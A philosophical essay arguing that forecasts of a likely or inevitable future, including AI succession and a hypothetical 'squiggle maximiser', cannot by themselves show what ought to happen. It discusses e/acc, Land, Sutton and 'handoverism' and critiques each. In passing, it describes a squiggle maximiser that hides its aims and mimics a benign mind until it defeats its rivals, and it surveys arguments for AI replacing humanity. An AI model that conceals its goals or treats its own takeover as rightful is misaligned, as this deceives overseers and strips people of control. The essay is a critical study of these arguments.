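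The inference about squiggles starts with an "ought" that has no end attached and is meant to end with one that has normative force. On Finlay's theory, the speaker must add an end, and the forecast doesn't determine which. The universe ought to become squiggles if the end is that there be as many squiggles as possible, but not if the end is that lives go well. If the speaker proposes "that the most probable future comes about" as the end, then squiggles are what ought to happen. But this is a bridge premise in different words, and the speaker still has to explain why anyone should care about that end.

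On Finlay's account, calling squiggles an end in themselves does not support a future of squiggles over one of flourishing. Finlay allows that some moral claims name their own end, so that "suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" is short for "in order that suffering not be inflicted on them, it ought not to be". That is trivially true, and Finlay thinks people say such things to demand concern for the end. Matthew Chrisman, in *Confusion of Tongues*, a review of Finlay's 2014 book of that name, objects that this makes too many claims true. "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" is also true on this reading, because Max is certain to be counting blades of grass, given that he is counting them. Chrisman suggests that Finlay might treat people who reject the claim about grass as disagreeing with the speaker's preferences rather than with a belief, but he isn't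 sure this would work. The same reading makes it true both that the universe ought to be squiggles for its own sake and that it ought to be flourishing for its own sake.

The person who calls human distaste irrelevant probably wants an "ought" that doesn't depend on anybody's ends. Finlay denies that one exists. He considers Cepheus, a king in Greek myth who must sacrifice either his kingdom or his daughter. If Cepheus's only ends were saving his kingdom and saving his daughter, Finlay says, he could still decide what to do, but there would be no further fact about which he ought to choose. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, but those who believe in an "ought" independent of all ends don't usually define it as likelihood. Rejecting Finlay's view on this point therefore doesn't justify inferring that the likely outcome ought to happen.

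### How much an end matters

Evers's main objection concerns reasons. It seems that someone ought to do something if and only if the reasons for doing it outweigh the reasons against it, and a theory of "ought" should explain why.

When someone has only one end, Finlay can explain why they ought to do what the strongest reasons support. In Evers's example, a pool player wants to pocket a ball. Chalk stops the cue from slipping, and this fact is a reason to chalk the cue because it explains why chalking makes success more likely. The act supported by the strongest reasons is the one that makes success most likely, which is also what the player ought to do.

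The explanation fails when reasons come from different ends. Suppose one plan gives a town a 90 per cent chance of tidy lawns, and another gives it a 60 per cent chance of clean water. The first plan is more likely to achieve its end, but the reasons for the second are much stronger because clean water matters more. Combining the ends into one isn't a general solution, since two ends can be incompatible, and then no plan can achieve both. Evers concludes that Finlay's theory lacks a measure of how important each end is, and that probability can't provide one.

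Finlay suggested to Evers that the weight of reasons might depend on expected utility, the probability-weighted score a paperclip maximiser uses to pick its actions. If tidy lawns are worth 1 and clean water is worth 100, the first plan, with a 90% chance of tidy lawns, scores 0.9, and the second, with a 60% chance of clean water, scores 60. In *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, Evers (2011) develops the suggestion and finds that it doesn't restore the logical link between "ought" and the weight of reasons. An act can be the surest way to achieve an end that nobody cares much about, so that one ought to do it in order to achieve that end even though the balance of reasons doesn't favour it.

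Finlay could make every "ought" relative to the end of maximising expected utility, but Evers sees two problems with this. Often only one act maximises it, so "ought" would mean the same as "must". And since utility measures how much somebody cares about each outcome, a moral claim would be partly a claim about the speaker's own preferences. Finlay wants to avoid that because of an objection from the philosopher Richard Joyce, who imagined a judge at Nuremberg condemning the defendants only "by our moral standards". Evers therefore replaces the logical link with a looser one, that people normally say someone ought to do something only if they care more about its being done than about the alternatives.

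Finlay later answered the problem of several ends with a case philosophers often discuss. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither saves nine. Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither. Finlay says the relevant end is to save at least nine, because the rescuers prefer to pursue that outcome once they have considered the value of the lives and the odds. Blocking neither shaft is the surest way to achieve that end. On this account, people weigh their ends against each other first, and then use "ought" only to compare likelihoods relative to the end they have settled on.

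Finlay admits that some cases still cause trouble for his account. If six miners are in one shaft and four in the other, it seems that the rescuers ought to block the shaft with six but don't have to. Yet in order to save six, they must block it. Finlay suspects that the difference comes from what listeners infer from the speaker's choice of word, rather than from what the two words mean. On this view, "ought" suggests that the option is the best of several acceptable ones, and "must" suggests that it is the only acceptable one.

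His reply protects the definition but leaves Evers's point about importance largely intact. A probability of 0.7 doesn't determine how much squiggles matter compared with lives that go well. Someone has to judge that, whether the judgement is part of the meaning of "ought" or comes before it.

### What ought to be and what somebody ought to do

Some uses of "ought" don't concern anybody's actions. Chrisman's example is "There ought not be childhood death and disease", which could be true even if no one could prevent any of it. "Sarah ought to keep her promise" tells a particular person what to do. Finlay treats both kinds as claims about states of affairs, so that "Max ought to mingle with the crowd" becomes "it ought to be the case that Max mingles with the crowd". He acknowledges that other philosophers think some uses relate a person directly to an action, and he assumes his own view in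 the article without defending it.

In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, John Horty (2001) argues against reducing what people ought to do to what ought to be. Suppose a woman can either keep five dollars or bet them, and betting will leave her with ten dollars or nothing. In the best outcome, she bets and ends up with ten dollars. If what ought to be is whatever holds in the best outcome, then it ought to be that she bets. But it doesn't follow that she ought to bet, because she might lose the money. Similarly, even if the best possible future is one in which a laboratory builds a superintelligence and all goes well, it doesn't follow that the laboratory ought to take the risk.

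What ought to be can also conflict with what somebody ought to do. A referee may think the better team ought to win and still have a duty to disallow its goal. So even if a universe of squiggles ought to exist, it wouldn't follow that engineers ought to build the machine, or that everyone else ought to let them. The person in the original case, who wants people to ignore their distaste, needs one premise to show that squiggles ought to exist and another to show what people should do about it.

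### If only one future is possible

Some people would drop the probabilities and argue that squiggles are inevitable. Their argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is the reason nobody has a duty to lift a lorry with one hand:

1. A universe of squiggles is the only possible future.
2. Nothing ought to happen unless it can happen.
3. So no other future ought to happen.
4. Therefore a universe of squiggles ought to happen.

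The principle is much more plausible for actions than for states of affairs. It would be unfair to blame a doctor for failing to cure a child with an incurable disease, but many people would still say that the child ought not to be dying. Premise 2 takes a principle about what people ought to do and applies it to what ought to be.

Even if we accept premise 2, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. We would also need to assume that some future ought to happen. If nobody can save a patient, it may be false that she ought to live, but it doesn't follow that she ought to die.

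Standard deontic logic, the textbook formal system for obligation and permission, seems to provide the missing step. In this system, it ought to be that p if p holds in all of the best possible worlds. Suppose we consider only the futures that are still possible at a given moment. The best of them are among them, so anything that holds in all the futures still possible also holds in all the best ones. Hence

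if p is settled, then it ought to be that p.

If squiggles are inevitable, they are settled, and the system yields the conclusion that they ought to happen.

The proof, however, doesn't depend on how the futures are ranked. It works equally well for every past death and for the fact that two and two make four. When only one future is left, it is both the best and the worst, so a logician who defined "it would be terrible that p" as "p holds in all the worst futures" could prove that squiggles would be terrible. Since this kind of "ought" applies automatically to every settled fact, it can't give any of them normative standing.

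Linguists have run into much the same problem. Finlay discusses the linguist Angelika Kratzer's standard theory of words like "must", in which the circumstances determine a set of possible worlds and a goal or ideal ranks them. Suppose a prisoner wants to go to Harlem but can't get out of his cell. He doesn't reach Harlem in any of the possible worlds, so they all tie for best, and he is in his cell in every one. The theory then implies that in order to go to Harlem he must stay in jail. One proposed fix is to apply such words only to things that the circumstances leave open, which would also block the proof about squiggles.

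Horty's logic of agency applies a similar restriction to actions. He represents time as a tree in which each moment may branch into several possible histories. An agent's choice rules out some of these histories, and the agent "sees to it" that p if p holds in every history that remains. For deliberate action, p must also have been false in some history that was open before the choice. Nobody can therefore deliberately see to it that two and two make four, or that squiggles come about once they are inevitable. Since agents in Horty's system ought to do only what they can do, nobody then ought to bring squiggles about or to prevent them.

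On Finlay's theory, people can still compare squiggles with flourishing after flourishing has become impossible. The usual formula for the probability of A given B divides the probability that both happen by the probability of B, so it gives no answer when B has probability zero. Finlay rejects the formula for this reason, since people sensibly discuss what they ought to do in circumstances that can't arise. Flourishing could therefore still be what ought to happen in order that lives go well, even though it won't happen.

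The argument from inevitability doesn't apply to an outcome that is only probable. If the probability of squiggles is 0.7, people still flourish in some possible futures. If these futures are the best, standard deontic logic implies that flourishing ought to happen. Raising the probability of squiggles to 0.999 makes no difference, because the logic ranks possible futures without using their probabilities.

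An outcome also becomes inevitable at a particular time. A man who gambles away his rent on Monday can't pay it on Friday, and perhaps by then it is no longer true that he ought to. But he still ought to have kept the money on Monday, when he could have. If squiggles become inevitable only when a laboratory switches on its machine, the engineers can't defend switching it on by pointing out afterwards that no other future is possible.

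## Evolution, history and physics as moral standards

An engineer who defends a future as inevitable relies on facts about one machine. A more ambitious defence appeals to the direction of the whole world. On this view, if evolution, history or physics carries the world towards some state, that state is right and people who resist it are wrong. This principle connects the predictive and moral senses of "ought", so anyone who accepts it can get from a forecast to a moral verdict without confusing the two, but they still need a reason to accept it.

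### More evolved conduct

The philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), ranked conduct by how well it fits means to ends. He compared a single-celled animal that swims at random, and soon starves or meets a predator, with a rotifer, a microscopic creature that draws in food with moving hairs and contracts when disturbed. The rotifer usually lives longer, and Spencer called its conduct more evolved. In his account, the most evolved conduct lengthens and enriches the agent's own life, raises offspring successfully and lets others do the same, and human societies approach it as they give up war and live by trade and mutual aid. Spencer concluded that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct.

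G. E. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, replied that the theory of evolution shows only which conduct is more evolved. If Spencer used "better" and "more evolved" to mean the same thing, his view was open to what philosophers now call the open question argument. Someone who knows that an act is highly evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether a man known to be unmarried is a bachelor. "Good" and "highly evolved" therefore don't mean the same thing. Moore called the mistake of defining "good" as a natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

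The argument has a well-known gap, which is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a high degree of evolution. But chemists had evidence that water was H₂O, since the identity explained how water behaves. Someone who identifies the good with the evolved would need comparable evidence, most obviously from cases where people already have firm views about what is good. Tapeworms seem to count against the identity, since they evolved from free-living ancestors and lost their guts along the way, which few people would consider an improvement.

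Moore suspected that Spencer didn't hold the view Moore was attacking. Elsewhere in the book, Spencer assumes that conduct is good if it brings more pleasure than pain, which makes being more evolved only a sign that conduct is good. For the sign to be reliable, more evolved conduct would always have to be pleasanter on the whole, which Moore thought extremely hard to prove. A squiggle maximiser would be a counterexample, because it would be far more evolved than any animal, judged by its skill in fitting means to ends, but would bring nobody pleasure. Spencer could refuse to call its conduct evolved on the grounds that it stops everyone else from living. But then he would be valuing lives, and the skill would matter only for their sake.

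Moore allowed that one can say without fallacy that evolution has produced better and better things. But to draw guidance from this, one must find out which features made the later things better and whether evolution will preserve them. He also insisted that evolution is a temporary historical process, which depends on conditions that may change.

### The fittest and the best

Ten years earlier, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most prominent public defender, had attacked the "ethics of evolution" in a lecture at Oxford. He blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best", which has a moral flavour. In nature, what is fittest depends on the conditions. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* reported his main example. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, plants might become more and more stunted, until the fittest survivors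 were lichens and microscopic organisms like the ones that turn snow red.

Huxley described the chalk downs of southern England in the introduction he added in 1894, published with the lecture as *Evolution and Ethics*. If the downs are left alone, natural selection covers them in turf, weeds and gorse, which are the fittest plants only in the sense that they are best adapted to the place. Anyone who wants to grow fruit there has to build a wall, dig the ground and keep the gorse out. Huxley thought that a society similarly makes moral progress by checking the struggle for existence at every step, so that the ethically best people survive rather than merely the best adapted.

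The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that human beings might lose such a contest with the universe. That fear doesn't count against Huxley's moral claim, since gorse can overrun a garden without being better than fruit. John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, raised a deeper objection, that gardeners are as much a part of nature as weeds and use one part of nature to control another. If so, Huxley was wrong to oppose the ethical process to the natural one. But Dewey's objection doesn't help people who want to take their morals from nature's direction, because if the garden and the gorse are equally natural, following nature gives no reason to choose one over the other.

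### Twentieth-century defences

The embryologist C. H. Waddington revived the evolutionary standard in a 1941 article in *Nature* and in his 1942 book *Science and Ethics*. Starting from psychoanalysis, he argued that children form a conscience through their dealings with their parents and the rest of the world, so moral beliefs are products of experience and scientists can study what those beliefs do. He thought that they make social evolution possible, that scientists can discover the direction of that evolution, and that this direction is good on any realistic definition of "good".

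His psychology explains how people come to have moral beliefs, but people can acquire a false belief in the same way as a true one. The appeal to what moral beliefs do has a further problem, because something can perform its function well without the result being good. The function of a snake's venom is to kill or disable prey, and a biologist can tell whether a venom gland works well without forming any view about whether the poisoning is good. Similarly, scientists could learn that a moral code speeds up social evolution and still not know whether that is good.

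In 1943 Julian Huxley, Thomas Henry's grandson, gave a lecture in the same Oxford series and defended evolution as a moral standard, which his grandfather had opposed. He held that whatever promotes open development is right and whatever frustrates it is wrong. The philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture in *Mind* in 1944 and distinguished several ways evolution might bear on ethics. It might explain why people have moral feelings, and it might help them predict the effects of their actions, which is useful once they know which effects are good. But they can't learn from it which effects are good in themselves.

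Julian Huxley's own idea of progress illustrates Broad's point. He knew that most lines of descent end in extinction or narrow specialisation. He counted as progressive only those that led to more control over the environment, more independence from it and eventually more knowledge, and he chose them because he admired where they led.

In *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), the historian of science Robert Richards argued from human nature rather than from where evolution is heading. He claimed that natural selection has given people a disposition to care for the good of their community, and that acting for that good is what people mean by acting morally. He concluded that since evolution has made people moral beings, they ought to act for the community's good. To the objection that this derives "ought" from "is", he replied that such derivations are common. For example, someone who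 sees lightning and knows how storms work can conclude that thunder ought to follow. Richards thought the causal setting justifies the "ought" in both cases, and that the "ought" is moral in the human case because the setting is a moral one.

The "ought" in the thunder case is predictive. If the human case works the same way, it supports only the expectation that people will usually help their community. Evolution has also made people aggressive, so by the same reasoning they ought to start fights. Richards can answer that this "ought" isn't moral, because fighting doesn't serve the community. But then the moral "ought" rests on his claim about what morality is, and the evolutionary history adds only that people are inclined to help their community.

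He reasonably replied to critics who expected more that other moral theories also end by appealing to what people already believe, so evolutionary ethics is no worse off. Even if he is right, his theory doesn't support someone who endorses squiggles, because its standard is the evolved moral sense of human beings, and by that standard people ought to stop the machine.

### What the logic rules out

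Richards's storms raise the question whether any argument can lead from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published some examples that seemed to do so, including one like this:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because "A or B" follows from A. If the conclusion counts as moral, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it counts as factual, then it and the factual claim that tea-drinking is not common in England together imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, some valid argument has only factual premises and a moral conclusion. Prior also infers that undertakers ought to do whatever all church officers ought to do from the premise that undertakers are church officers.

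Nobody would learn how to treat New Zealanders from the first example, or what to ask of undertakers from the second. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell explained why in *Barriers to Implication* (2010), starting with a simpler case. No list of white swans entails that all swans are white, because one could add a black swan to the world and every item on the list would still be true. They treat "ought" in a similar way, but keep all the facts and change only how possible worlds are ranked from better to worse. They call a sentence descriptive if such a change never affects its truth, and normative if, whenever it is true, some change of ranking would make it false.

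Descriptive premises that could all be true together don't entail any normative conclusion, because the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. In any situation where the premises are true, either the conclusion is already false or some new ranking makes it false while the premises stay true.

Prior's sentence about tea falls into neither category. The sentence is true on every ranking if tea-drinking is common, but otherwise its truth depends on the ranking. His examples therefore don't break the rule. Russell refined these definitions in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) to deal with further counterexamples.

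"The probability of squiggles is 0.999" is a descriptive sentence, and so is any report of where evolution has been going. As long as other futures are possible, neither entails that squiggles ought to happen. But this result doesn't show that every premise linking facts to values is false. Someone who thinks goodness is a high degree of evolution will say that the facts allow only one correct ranking, just as water has only one correct chemical formula. They can accept the proof, which concerns what follows by logic alone, but they still have to defend the claim that goodness and a high degree of evolution are the same thing.

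### Siding with the coming power

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper discusses people who take their moral standard from history, as part of a wider criticism of historicism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes historicism as the view that history follows laws towards a necessary end. Marx, for example, predicted that capitalism would collapse and communism would replace it. In chapter 22, Popper imagines a Marxist who doesn't want to moralise and claims to support the workers on scientific grounds alone. This Marxist argues that the ruling class and its morality are bound to disappear, that the workers and their morality are bound to win, and that resisting this would be as mad as resisting gravity.

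Popper used the term "moral futurism" for the view that coming might is right. He compared it with moral positivism, the view that present might is right, so that the standards now in force are right because they are in force.

He objects that whether to adopt the morality of the future, just because it is the morality of the future, is itself a moral question, which no amount of foresight can answer. Suppose two people in 1940 both believe that the Nazis will rule Europe for centuries and decide what its schools teach. One joins the party and the other hides refugees. They agree about the future, so the forecast can't settle which of them is right. If the first says that resistance is pointless, that is a claim about what resistance can achieve and gives no reason to admire the winners.

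A futurist also has to say which date's morality counts, because what is right by the morality of 2500 may be wrong by the morality of 2100. Choosing the latest possible date doesn't help, because on the usual physical picture the universe eventually runs down to a state with no people and no usable energy, even for making squiggles. Few futurists would treat that state as their ideal, so they must prefer an earlier stage for some reason other than how late it comes.

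Popper doubted that Marx himself was a futurist at heart, and thought that anger at the suffering of workers had moved him. Popper also rejected the forecast. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nobody can predict the course of society, because the growth of knowledge affects it and nobody can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow. This argument works well against detailed political prophecies but less well against rough ones, since someone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves in advance. Popper's moral objection doesn't depend on this argument, and holds even against a futurist whose predictions all come true.

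### Land's selected minds

The philosopher Nick Land gave machine intelligence the role that Marx had given the workers. In *Against Orthogonality*, a blog post from 2013, he denied that a superintelligence could have just any final goal. He claimed that the only real purposes are the drives Omohundro had listed, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Nature, he wrote, has never produced a final goal except by letting some useful means grow out of proportion. He then argued that a mind which uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for anything else, so competition will select minds that want only to improve themselves. He ended this part of his case by asking whether readers "really want to fight this".

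Land's history of final goals may be roughly right, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped genes spread. Parents nevertheless love their children, not the spread of their genes, and many would still love a child who could never have children. If useful means keep turning into final goals in this way, the result should be a variety of final goals, perhaps including some odd ones.

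The prediction about competition has a gap too, because a squiggle maximiser can put off making squiggles and behave just like Land's ideal mind until it has beaten its rivals. Land's argument requires either that squiggle maximisers can't wait or that the competition never ends.

His closing question adds no argument about value. Declining to fight a very strong opponent may be prudent, but Land was claiming more than that. When people protested that humanity would be finished if he was right, he answered that the Sun will one day destroy the Earth and nobody draws conclusions about astrophysics from that. He is correct that an unwelcome forecast can still be true, but the forecast about the Sun doesn't show that it ought to destroy the Earth.

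The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), accepted much of Land's picture of competition but drew the opposite moral. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1. If all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699.

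If k farms have no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − k dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − k. Farms without filters always earn $300 more than farms with them, so competition favours going without at every stage. The average profit is 700 − 0.7k, which falls as more farmers give up their filters and reaches zero when all of them have. Competition optimises relative success well, but it ends in a state that every farmer thinks is worse than the one they started from.

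Alexander feared that unlimited competition would eliminate everything people value, as it had the filters. Art, love and eventually consciousness would disappear wherever they hindered winning more than they helped. His remedy was to put a "Gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligence that optimises for human values and keeps competition within bounds. The plan is at least as ambitious as anything in Land's writing, and a Gardener with slightly wrong values could do enormous harm. But one can reject the remedy and still accept the point of the lake example, that what wins a competition may be worse for everyone, including the competitors.

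### The "will of the universe"

In 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who then used the pseudonym Beff Jezos, helped to found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement in favour of developing technology as fast as possible. He explained its reasoning under the name beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The notes are a loose list of points, but the main argument runs as follows:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings.
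2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder.
3. Replicators do this well, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, which helps living things find resources. With enough scale it becomes conscious.
5. Firms and states are larger organisms, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation.
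6. Free competition maintains variety, and so adapts better than control from above.
7. People should therefore help the process to accelerate, and so follow the "will of the universe".

The seventh step is about what people should do, but the first six only describe the world, and none of them supplies the premise that people should help along whatever physics favours. The wording also changes between step 2, where matter turns free energy into entropy, and Verdon's description of the "will of the universe", where civilisations turn free energy into "utility". A forest fire produces plenty of entropy, and hardly anyone wants more entropy for its own sake. Most people would like more utility, if that means things that are useful or good for somebody.

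A reader replied to beff with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills that she die and her nutrients return to the soil. He spends the rest of the appointment describing the nitrogen cycle. His biology may be accurate, but it doesn't justify leaving her untreated.

The advice in step 7 is even stranger given the second law of thermodynamics, because total entropy increases whether civilisation grows or shrinks, and regulating a computer company can't violate that law. Everybody already follows the will of the universe if it is simply what the laws of physics require. If it is instead a tendency that people can resist, anyone giving this advice has to explain why they shouldn't.

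### What England's inequality bounds

The physics in the notes comes from Jeremy England, who in *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) derived a limit on how little entropy a replicator can produce. He started from a known relation between the probability of a microscopic process and the probability of the same process running backwards: the more heat a process releases, the less likely its reversal. He extended this from single molecular paths to large groups of states, such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". For a replicator that copies itself at rate g, and whose copies fall back into their ingredients at rate δ, the result is

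ln(g/δ) ≤ βΔq + Δs

Here Δq is the heat released for each copy, β is one divided by the temperature (in energy units), and Δs is the change in the replicator's own entropy. The right-hand side is therefore the total entropy produced per copy. The inequality means that something that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart must produce entropy.

England applied it to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in about an hour and whose chemical bonds have a half-life of about four years. Four years is roughly 35,000 hours, so g/δ is about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. Making each copy must therefore produce at least 10.5 units of entropy. A molecule that produced 50 units would also satisfy the inequality, however slowly it copied itself.

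Rearranging the formula gives g ≤ δ × exp(βΔq + Δs), so the ceiling on the copying rate rises exponentially with the entropy produced. Step 2 in Verdon's argument treats this sort of limit as a forecast, but the actual rate need not rise with the ceiling. The inequality alone does not imply that systems producing more entropy are more likely to exist, that evolution will produce intelligence, or that companies will grow.

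England's later work on dissipative adaptation is closer to what Verdon needs, because it does concern which arrangements of matter are likely. When an outside source of energy drives a system, the relative probability of two outcomes depends partly on how much work the system absorbed and dissipated on the way to each. It also depends on the energies of the two states, how easily the system can reach them, and how much the absorbed work fluctuates. More dissipation makes an outcome more likely only if these other factors don't outweigh it. In 2021 England and colleagues reported experiments on swarms of small robots, which tended to settle into patterns where the driving forces caused less random motion. That result doesn't fit a simple rule that the most likely outcome is the one that dissipates the most energy.

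But suppose step 2 were true. A squiggle maximiser dismantling stars would capture an enormous amount of free energy and turn nearly all of it into heat. It might do better by the standard of entropy than any human civilisation, so someone who adopts that standard has no objection to squiggles.

### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Step 6 relies on a theorem that the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, and Verdon infers that variety must be protected. In the simplest case, where offspring exactly resemble their parents, the increase in average fitness over one generation equals the variance divided by the average. If half a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts an increase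 of 0.5. In the next generation, a quarter of the population is of the first type and three quarters are of the second, so the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, as predicted.

Fisher's theorem covers only variance that offspring inherit in a regular way, and George Price showed in 1972 that it describes only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly. Average fitness can therefore fall if the environment deteriorates at the same time. Alexander's lake shows a similar effect. Farms without filters always earn more than farms with them, so they spread, but average profits decline because each new one pollutes the water for all. An economist who looked only at the variation between farms would expect profits to grow.

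Applying the theorem to firms also requires a counterpart to inheritance. Companies copy each other's methods, but imperfectly and often deliberately. "Fitness" here means the number of copies left behind, so a method of defrauding customers can have high fitness.

Verdon still has a reasonable point about variety. Officials who regulate a new technology often can't foresee its uses, and if many people are free to experiment, they will sometimes find uses that no planner would have. This is an argument about how to discover good things. It becomes weaker as mistakes get larger and harder to correct, and it is weakest for a single experiment that could kill everyone.

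### Growth for the sake of its benefits

Many supporters of e/acc probably care much less about thermodynamics than the notes suggest. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes the movement mainly as a reaction to pessimism in Silicon Valley. One anonymous supporter urges people to build families, start-ups and energy systems for those who come next. According to the article, the movement's founders have repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare and object only to letting fear direct research.

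On one reading, e/acc resembles an ordinary argument for economic growth. Growth has brought vaccines, cheap food and longer lives, and excessive caution could deprive people of similar benefits. This argument may well be right about many technologies. It assumes that human lives should go well, so its supporters should want growth to slow down if faster growth would make those lives go badly.

In the notes, consciousness is another candidate for the source of value. Verdon speaks of spreading the "light of consciousness" to the stars and says he has no particular loyalty to biological life. He dismisses the fear that unconscious machines might take over, because he expects them to be at an evolutionary disadvantage. If he is wrong, unconscious machines could outcompete conscious beings, and he would have to choose between consciousness and competitive success. Anyone who would then choose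 consciousness was never using the direction of evolution as a moral standard.

### Succession to AI

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives perhaps the clearest recent statement of the argument that AI should be welcomed because it is inevitable. The abstract of one of his talks, in *The future of AI*, presents the arrival of AI as an unavoidable stage in cosmic history, "in which case it should be embraced". He had already defended such a view in 2023. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI could displace humanity from existence and that people should not resist succession. The same article reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution".

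In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that either AI or humans enhanced by AI will take over. No government or organisation controls the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at human-level intelligence. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

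Patel accepted all four, though each is open to doubt. Without a world government, it is hard to stop research, but countries have still signed treaties restricting weapons. The claim about power is only roughly true among people, since the cleverest are rarely in charge. Sutton's argument is still serious, and his conclusion may be correct.

Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should welcome whatever form it takes. Sutton himself says that succession could turn out well or badly, and its inevitability makes it more important to try to influence which kind arrives. Patel compared the case with political change in Russia before the revolution, when someone who thought the tsar had to go would still have wanted to know what would replace him.

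Sutton's other remarks give the reasons that actually support his position. He thinks humanity's record is poor enough that change is worth some risk. He says that understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, and that designed minds are a new stage in a universe that has so far produced stars, planets and living replicators. He finds it arrogant for one species to demand permanent control, and he wants changes to be voluntary. These are claims about value that people can debate on their merits. The demand that change be voluntary may even count against succession, because most people would presumably refuse it.

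He also says that people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If so, people who accept that the succession is inevitable still have that choice, just as someone who is certain that a war is coming can build shelters without welcoming the war.

Sutton also made a moral case for machine freedom. At a 2023 conference described in Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong and that some of them might be more like citizens. This argument does not depend on succession being likely. According to Rifat, the participants agreed that technological progress can look inevitable when it isn't, because history contains unforeseen downturns in which culture and individual decisions mattered.

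### Why the idea spreads

In his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why people come to believe that AI should replace humanity. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good. People are also saddened by the thought of becoming obsolete and dislike being on the losing side of history. Kulveit argues that these tensions are uncomfortable and that cultural evolution will tend to produce stories that relieve them. A story in which machines are the rightful next stage of the cosmos lets their builders see themselves as heroes rather than as a danger. He lists "narratives of inevitability" among the usual ingredients of such stories, along with contempt for human beings and the idea that AIs are our children, and he quotes Verdon's thermodynamics as an example of confusion about value.

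The account is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations and a general theory of how ideas spread, not with surveys that might show how common the mechanism is. Explaining why a belief spreads also doesn't refute it by itself. Fear and group loyalty may help opposing views spread too, and a comforting belief is sometimes true. Kulveit says he is setting truth aside and puts his direct objections in an appendix. There he accuses successionists of switching between the claim that some kind of succession might someday be desirable and the claim that the kind likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good. The first claim is much easier to defend, but anyone who argues from what is probable needs the second.

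A later essay, *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, distinguishes two further things people may mean. Control successionists want AI rather than humans to steer the future. Experiential successionists would accept a universe with no humans or animals, in which only AIs have experiences. The essay compares them to a man who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones, and warns that people can't define happiness or love precisely enough to let a machine maximise the definition. One commenter replied by describing an improved forest, with giant climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, which most people might well prefer. The reply makes a good case that some successors could be better than what they replace, but it argues from their appeal rather than their probability.

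The people Vox met at a symposium in New York in September 2025 mostly argue this way. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the symposium's organiser, Dan Faggella, as hoping for a "worthy successor" that could spread consciousness and value further than humans can. The word "worthy" commits him to opposing an unworthy successor, such as a squiggle maximiser, even if that one is more likely.

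Some critics accept the cosmic point of view but dispute the forecast. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* appeals to the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The process that led from the first living things to modern civilisation has kept producing novelty for billions of years, while AI has a short record and has relied on humans for most of its improvement. Someone who wants the universe to go on developing should therefore bet on humanity. The rule is crude, and it is unclear why AI shouldn't count as the latest product of the same long process. But the argument shows that the case for succession depends heavily on which process one decides to follow.

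### The dispute over handing over control

In November 2026 the question reached the heads of the largest AI companies under the name "handoverism". Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that the news site Axios cited sources who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans "will and should" safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic disputed this portrayal. "Will" is a forecast and "should" is a recommendation, and a person could accept either without the other.

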